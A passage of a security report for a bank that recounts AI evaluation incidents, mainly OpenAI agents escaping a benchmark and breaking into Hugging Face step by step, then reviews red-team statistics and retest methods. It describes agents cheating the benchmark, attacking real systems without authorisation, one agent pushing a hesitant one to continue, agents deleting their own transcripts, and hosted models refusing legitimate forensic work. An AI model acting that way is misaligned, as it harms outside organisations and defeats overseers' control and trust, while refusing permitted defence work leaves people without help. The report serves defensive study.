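The approval should also cover everything else that affects the result. For the fraud model, that includes the configuration, the code that prepares each payment, and the score above which the bank blocks a payment. For the assistant, it includes the instructions and the list of tools. If an outside provider runs the assistant's model, the bank has no file to hash, but it can request a fixed version and run the same small set of tests every day. Those tests should reveal a large change but probably not a backdoor.

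### Evaluations that reached real organisations

A test environment can also harm people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The models' task was to attack simulated networks, and according to the prompt, they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, and neither company had noticed. For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

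In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident was in April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not detected anything.

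Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards it adds to its public products, because it wanted to measure what they could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Testing without them is a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but containing the model then depends mostly on how well the test environment is isolated.

Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the permitted systems. Such a list is worth adding, but it would be a weak control, whereas a firewall works whatever the model believes. In all four runs of the most serious incident, the model eventually recognised that its target was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them.

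About one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in, so a trial of a few hundred runs would probably have missed the problem. A single attempt to connect to an outside address from each test environment would have exposed the open route immediately. The bank should make that check before every evaluation, including those a supplier runs for it, and cancel the evaluation if the connection succeeds. It should also give invented companies web addresses with endings reserved for testing, because in one incident the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

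These checks find routes left open by mistake. They would not have been enough in OpenAI's July evaluation, where the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

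## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, stage by stage

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. No human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in programs, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. They left their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and tried to steal them.

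According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret string that marks a task as solved. They kept going because they had read in the benchmark's paper and code that an agent must also use the intended flaw. OpenAI's own grader didn't check for that, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

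Unlike a red team, OpenAI had no permission from the owner of the systems its agents attacked. Schneier (2026) asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why prosecutors haven't charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its author's control. The act generally requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove when no person chose the target.

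### From a dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called workers, which convert user-uploaded datasets into a searchable form. Workers constantly open files from strangers, so they are a natural starting point for an attack.

On 10 July, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed on the internet, which allowed it to write to other people's accounts. The tokens were probably convenient rather than necessary, since anyone can open an account and upload a dataset.

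Early on, the agents tried and failed to make a worker contact the cloud's metadata service, which hands out credentials. Elastic notes that the worker could fetch data only from a list of permitted addresses. The agents then tried the worker's local files, which the list didn't protect.

HDF5, a file format for large sets of numbers, lets a file point to data stored somewhere else. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker itself, and the worker returned their contents. These included its source code and its environment variables, which held secrets and tokens. Later that day, the agents put a template in a dataset's configuration, and the worker evaluated it as code, which let the agents run their own commands. OpenAI describes both flaws as previously unknown, so Hugging Face could not have prevented the attack by installing updates.

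By 12 July, the agents had spread from one worker's pod to several clusters, where they had administrator rights or control of the machines running the containers. They collected credentials for Kubernetes, databases, messaging, code repositories and cloud services from workers in four regions. OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of servers but gained full administrator control of only one. This is consistent with their wider access to clusters, because a cluster administrator can do a great deal without taking over each machine in it.

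| Stage | Misplaced trust | Control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Using exposed tokens | Hugging Face still accepted tokens that strangers could find online | Search for exposed tokens and cancel them |
| Reading the worker's files | The worker followed a file path chosen by the uploader | Let the worker read only the uploaded dataset |
| Running code on the worker | The worker evaluated a template written by the uploader | Treat configuration as plain data |
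| Taking secrets from the worker | The worker held credentials that were useful beyond its current job | Issue short-lived credentials for one job |
| Taking over the machine | The cluster let a worker's identity gain rights over the machine | Refuse pods that request administrator rights or the machine's own files |
| Taking cluster and cloud credentials | Credentials found in one place worked for many services | Give each service its own narrow identity |
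| Moving to other clusters | Clusters accepted powerful identities from elsewhere | Use a separate identity for each cluster and block unneeded connections |

Elastic recommends most of these controls. The table's faults for the last three stages are partly inferred from Elastic's advice and Hugging Face's repairs, so they're less certain.

Short-lived credentials seem the most valuable control on the list because they would have helped no matter which flaw the agents used to get in, while the first two repairs to the worker each close one route. The credentials also need narrow permissions because an intruder on the worker, as on a training machine, may be able to request new ones.

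The agents sent the results of their commands through Hugging Face's API and datasets they controlled on its site. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar addresses would have allowed this traffic, because workers also contact Hugging Face for legitimate purposes. To stop it, the company would have had to restrict which datasets a worker could write to.

A bank whose systems read files from shops can test most of this path as an assumed breach. Its testers start inside the program that reads the files and list every secret and internal service they can reach.

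### The two accounts of the entry

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, and a fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier reprints much of the second account's summary.

| | 16 July | 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | OpenAI's models, during an evaluation |
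| First entry flaw | A dataset loader that ran remote code | A dataset that made the worker disclose local files |
| Second entry flaw | Template injection in a dataset's configuration | The same |
| Recorded events | More than 17,000 | About 17,600 |
| Data accessed | Some internal datasets, with customer data still under review | Five datasets and some operational records |

The first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026, described both flaws as ways to run code. The later correction about the first flaw changes what other companies should fix. A company that relied on the first account might have turned off remote code in datasets and considered itself safe, but the worker could still have disclosed its files.

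Several of Elastic's recommended detection rules flag a worker that starts an unexpected program, such as a command shell. The first theft of secrets needed no such program because the worker's normal software read the files. Those rules could have raised an alert when the agents began running commands, but by then the agents already had some of the credentials. Elastic also recommends watching for the use of stolen credentials, which would have offered a better chance of noticing the first theft.

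### What the agents took and what they left alone

According to the 27 July summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. They also read operational records about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages. In its first account, it said it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI adds that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform.

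HiddenLayer, the security company that reported the malicious trending model in May, provided some evidence from outside the two companies. It found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, including four different systems for controlling compromised machines remotely. The repositories confirm that the agents stole files, but they can't confirm that everything else was untouched, because the agents uploaded the objects over less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108.

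Those repositories were public, so others could have downloaded the stolen files too. Hugging Face was right to replace credentials widely, including some it had no proof the agents had used.

Customers seem to have escaped serious harm largely because the agents were pursuing a different goal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the result. The agents had credentials for code repositories and had reached the company's source-control systems. An attacker trying to alter software or models might have done much more damage with the same access.

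### How the two companies noticed

The attack was flagged by a system Hugging Face uses to sort through its security logs and connect related signals with language models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said at the Slush conference that the security team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the parallel attempts and odd methods soon suggested the attacker wasn't a person.

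Elastic lists other signs that responders noticed. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches contained words from the benchmark, which showed what they were looking for. Elastic advises using such signs only as context for other alerts. That seems right, since a better-organised group of agents might make few of these mistakes, and people make some of them too.

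The attack spread over a weekend. One of the repairs Hugging Face listed was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts had been taking longer, although the company's first account doesn't give the delay.

OpenAI took longer to realise what its agents had done. One of its own alerts on 19 July led it to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had told the FBI, according to a Reuters account in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted on 21 July that its models were responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This account is consistent with OpenAI's later timeline,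 but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May, which would have been an earlier chance to notice the agents' activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The researchers found no evidence that the May activity led to a breach. OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI described in its August report.

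### Why hosted models refused to help the investigators

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine the agents had used as a base. The machine belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face matched these logs with its platform's logs and used language models to work out what had happened. It first tried hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

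Scale's researchers had found a similar problem with refusals in a college cyber-defence competition, but here the refusals hindered the response to a real attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company's servers.

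OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to help Hugging Face's staff use OpenAI's models for defence. Vetting customers in this way could let a provider keep its safeguards for everyone else, but is of little use to a company that applies after an attack has begun. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure. A bank could test its chosen model on the logs and malicious files from an old red-team exercise, to see whether it refuses or makes mistakes.

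The resulting reconstruction is detailed but incomplete. Hugging Face's models deciphered most of the agents' disguised commands, but not all of them.

### How many agents took part

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour together. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

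These are estimates. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), the investigators warned that they had a very large amount of material to examine, that they had used AI agents to help, and that some activity had gone unrecorded. They also found that agents had learned to alter or delete their own transcripts.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, reports 17,613 recovered actions, an average of only about 25 for each of the 700 agents. Either many of the agents did very little, or much of their activity is missing from that total.

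The total also includes actions outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, with 4,914 of the actions on 9 and 10 July. OpenAI dates the first theft of a worker's secrets to 11 July, so more than a quarter of the recorded actions came before the agents were inside Hugging Face.

### Repairs

Hugging Face fixed both flaws used to gain entry, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports later changes, including wider monitoring, stricter network controls and more frequent replacement of administrators' tokens.

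The repairs listed on 16 July don't include removing standing credentials from the workers. If the workers still hold those credentials, another unknown flaw in a dataset reader could expose them again.

### What was new and what was familiar

Much of the path resembled the one Wiz's researchers took in 2024, when they used a malicious model to reach secrets on one of Hugging Face's clusters. In both cases, a program processed an untrusted file while it had access to credentials that were too powerful.

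The speed of the intrusion was new. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents performed 7,677 recorded actions, an average of about one every 11 seconds. A few people could match that rate briefly, but they would struggle to sustain it while also reading the results. Most of the agents' actions failed, but failures set them back little. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

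As with prompt injection, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. A company that has relied on attackers giving up can't expect agents to do so.

The lack of human direction was also new, at least for an attack of this size. Some agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and carried on. One paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems, but another then told it to continue and set a six-minute deadline. Anthropic's models had also continued after recognising that a target was real, so an agent's own doubts are a less reliable safeguard than restrictions it can't bypass.

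Ordinary limits on credentials and networks would have reduced what the agents could reach after the initial break-in, and the list of permitted addresses blocked one of their attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that basic security measures can't stop autonomous agents on their own. That may be true of the break-in itself, which used two unknown flaws.

Defenders also have less time to respond. The agents first ran commands on a worker on a Saturday and had reached several clusters by Sunday, so a security team that waited until Monday would have been too late. A bank's testers can use a harmless action to trigger a serious alert on a Saturday evening, then time how long someone takes to revoke the affected worker's credentials.

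## Which weaknesses exercises find most often, and which get fixed

The Hugging Face intrusion is unusually well documented, but one case can't show how common its weaknesses are. Neither can most published exercises, including IBM's seven client scenarios and Microsoft's lessons from 100 products. Estimating how common a weakness is requires knowing how many pipelines testers checked for it, including those where they didn't find it.

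Nobody appears to have published a count of the weaknesses that exercises find and that get fixed across whole pipelines. Researchers have instead counted documented attacks, and a penetration-testing company has released totals from its clients' tests.

### Techniques with and without a documented case

Patel and colleagues list 29 attack techniques and look for a real incident or red-team exercise that supports each one. They find a case for 26, including all eight techniques, such as phishing, that also occur in ordinary computer intrusions. Only 21 separate cases support these 26 techniques, because five cases each support two.

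Some of these cases were real attacks. For example, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a PyTorch dependency, and many users' machines installed it during routine updates. But at least ten of the 21 cases were authorised exercises or researchers' demonstrations. Patel and colleagues call Morris II, a prompt that spreads itself between email assistants, an incident, although its creators ran it only in a test environment. A documented case therefore shows that a technique can work, but not how often attackers use it.

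Their table has no cases of three techniques. One is flooding a detection system with meaningless data, known as chaff, so that staff waste time on false alarms. The others are extracting a model's hidden instructions and stealing information through the model's normal query interface.

Two of these gaps are easy to fill. Patel and colleagues mention researchers who cloned commercial translation services by querying them, but file that case under another technique. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a report of Bing Chat revealing secret information after a prompt injection. That leaves chaff as the only technique on the list without a case.

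### Two counts of attack scenarios

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, report studying 89 real-world attack scenarios, although their counts by source add up to 88 (15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers). They concluded that attackers most often targeted data collection, training, testing and inference (answering queries). Those four stages cover most of a model's life, so the finding does little to help a bank decide what to test first.

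Both researchers also worked on a larger study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), which reached the same conclusion about the four stages. It counted 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers.

The 26 cases were all those in ATLAS at the time, dated from 2016 to 2024. In the AI Incident Database, a search for attacks returned 254 records. Only 18 matched a known tactic or technique, and removing duplicates left 12. For the research papers, the team started from 14 well-known ones and used a language model to write a search query. The query returned 4,820 articles, from which the team drew a random sample of 300. GPT-4o then extracted the techniques. The sample can show which techniques researchers write about, but attackers may prefer others.

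The 12 incidents include a bank fraud that used a cloned voice and a theft from a cryptocurrency fund, neither of which was an attack on a machine-learning pipeline. The AI Incident Database supplied 60 scenarios to the first study and only 12 to the second, though it had kept growing, so the researchers' rules for what to include must explain most of the drop. Similarly, some of the growth in ATLAS, from 15 cases in the 2022 study to about 57 by May 2026, reflects more effort to collect cases.

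Foundjem and colleagues warn that their totals may reflect how common each kind of model is rather than how vulnerable it is. If companies run nine image classifiers for every language model, and attackers succeed equally often against both, nine-tenths of the cases will involve image classifiers. The researchers propose dividing by the number of reported incidents, but that wouldn't correct the problem because the missing figure is how many models of each kind companies use.

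They also searched the discussion pages of more than 800 machine-learning projects on GitHub and found 897 different CVE numbers in 94 of them. The most common flaws were ordinary ones, such as poor input checking and ways to crash a program. This method makes a project look worse if its users report security problems carefully. A project with no CVE numbers may be safe or may not have been checked.

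### What penetration tests found

Data from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, is better in one respect because it includes uneventful tests as well as dramatic ones. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test.

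The repair rate for generative AI findings has improved from a year earlier, when Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* put it at 21%. For APIs, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a rate of 77.3% in the latest data. Part of the gap between AI and APIs may exist because companies have had less time to fix AI findings, if most of those are recent.

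The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show that AI applications have a greater number of serious flaws than other software. In an application with one serious flaw and two minor ones, 33% of the findings are serious, while the figure is only 10% for an application with five serious flaws and 45 minor ones, which is probably less secure.

Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI findings and an estimated 40% of the serious ones. Testers rated about a third of the prompt injection findings as serious. Insecure output handling, in which an application passes a model's answer to other software without checking it, was next at 10.2%. Disclosure of sensitive information made up 6.2%, and excessive agency, meaning that a model has more power to act than it needs, made up 4%.

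Some of these percentages probably rest on very few findings. Cobalt puts insecure plugin design and model theft at 0.5% of findings, half of them serious. All the percentages are consistent with a total of about 400 AI findings, which would make the 0.5% two findings, one of them serious. They are also consistent with some larger totals, but the figure for model theft is weak evidence either way.

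The median time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt says this is because clients used to fix only the easy problems and have now started on harder ones. The data are consistent with this. Clients fixed 21 of every 100 serious findings in the earlier data and 38 in the later data. About half of those fixes were done by the median time, so clients had fixed about 10 findings by day 19 in the earlier data and about 19 by day 36 in the later data, which is roughly the same pace.

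The bank should track the share of all serious findings that it fixes within, say, 30 days, because a median that covers only fixed findings can't show whether a team has become slower. Cyentia Institute uses a similar measure, the half-life, which is the time taken to fix half of the high-risk findings. It ranges from 10 days at the best organisations to 249 days at the slowest tenth. Clients have fixed fewer than half of the serious AI findings, so those findings haven't yet reached their half-life.

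Managers may not know how slow repairs are. In a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners that accompanied the test data, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners.

Cobalt has an interest in these results, because its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) uses them to argue for a dedicated AI testing programme, which Cobalt could supply. The report also says that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one fixed, but a repair rate of 38% leaves about 1.6 open for each one fixed. Cyentia Institute analysed the data independently, but that can't correct for which companies chose to hire Cobalt or how Cobalt's testers rated their findings.

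### The kind of evidence behind each attack

The table gives one documented example for each main class of attack. "Disclosed flaw" means researchers found a weakness in a product or service and reported it.

| Attack class | Access needed | Stage affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen platform login | One employee's credential | Any | Authorised exercise: IBM's clients |
| Replaced model file | Write access to model storage | Release | Authorised exercise: IBM's clients |
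| Open dashboard | A network connection | Training | Real intrusion: ShadowRay |
| Compromised package | A token for publishing releases | Any | Real intrusion: LiteLLM |
| Malicious dataset | An account that can upload data | Data processing | Real intrusion: Hugging Face |
| Poisoned web text | A way to publish text | Data collection | Laboratory test: the 250-document study |
| Faked test result | The ability to submit an agent | Evaluation | Laboratory test: BenchJack |
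| Container escape | An ordinary customer account | Hosting | Disclosed flaw: NVIDIA's toolkit |
| Cache timing | An account and a guess at the text | Live service | Disclosed flaw: seven providers |
| Model extraction | Many queries | Live service | Authorised exercise: two OpenAI models |
| Evasion | The ability to submit inputs | Live service | Authorised exercise: Microsoft's Azure test |
| Prompt injection | A way to put text before the model | Live service | Authorised exercise: Gray Swan's contests |

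All three real intrusions used weaknesses that ordinary software also has, such as a missing login or a program that trusts files from unknown sources. Attackers may prefer these weaknesses because they are easier to exploit, but such intrusions are also easier to detect, because a stolen token or a strange program leaves traces that investigators know how to look for. If somebody had poisoned a commercial model with a few hundred documents, the developer might never find out. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for poisoning than it would be for stolen credentials.

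### Why the counts mislead

Most red-team reports are confidential because clients have little reason to publish their failures. The published reports mostly describe successful attacks, as IBM's and Wiz's do.

Case databases have a different bias, toward new techniques. ATLAS exists to describe techniques, so the first example of one adds more to it than the hundredth. If 1,000 companies lost models through exposed keys, ATLAS might describe one of those cases and give the same space to a clever demonstration that nobody has repeated.

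What testers find also depends on what clients hire them to test. Suppose the bank's assistant has 10 weaknesses and its training platform has 20. The bank pays for a thorough test of the assistant and a brief look at the platform, and the testers find all 10 weaknesses in the assistant but only two in the platform. In their report, 83% of the weaknesses would be in the assistant, when the true share is a third. This may partly explain why prompt injection ranks first in Cobalt's figures, since someone hired to test a chatbot usually can't examine its training data or model registry.

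The bank can roughly estimate how many weaknesses its testers missed by having two teams test the same systems separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which makes the total about 30. The teams found 25 between them, leaving about five undiscovered. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same difficult ones.

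### Patching a flaw and reducing a behaviour

Hugging Face could fix the worker that followed a file path supplied by an untrusted user, because programmers could find and change the code responsible. When a model follows instructions hidden in an email, no single line of code is at fault. The weakness comes from the same instruction-following ability that makes the model useful, so developers can usually only make such attacks less likely to succeed.

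In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models, which security staff often can't fix themselves. That is plausible for prompt injection, but it is a weak explanation for insecure output handling or excessive agency, because the customer's own developers decide what happens to a model's answers and what the model may do.

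The division between software and behaviour has exceptions. A developer that has clean data can remove a backdoor by retraining the model on that data, and some conventional weaknesses can only be reduced. Patel and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft accounts in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22%, though device code phishing can still get past it.

A retest of a software repair should show that the original attack fails for the intended reason, and that the fault is gone from every copy of the code, including copies in other projects, as with ShadowMQ. Testers should also look for ways around the repair, as Wiz did at SAP. They then need to check that the bank is running the repaired version.

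Repeating the original attack once is a much weaker test of a behavioural weakness. Suppose an injection worked on 20% of attempts before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, a single retry would fail 80% of the time, and the testers might wrongly close the finding. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be about 4.4% (0.8^14), and 14 is the smallest number of retries that brings this chance below 5%.

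It is better to measure the rate before and after the repair. If 40 of 200 attempts succeeded before and 10 of 200 succeed afterwards, the measured rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9% for the new rate. The testers should again include new attacks and ordinary emails.

The bank could record this weakness in its list of findings as reduced, with the new rate and a date for the next test, but should not mark it as closed. If an investigator has to confirm each payment, the testers should try to bypass that confirmation in a separate software test, since the bank's own programmers can fix any fault they find there.
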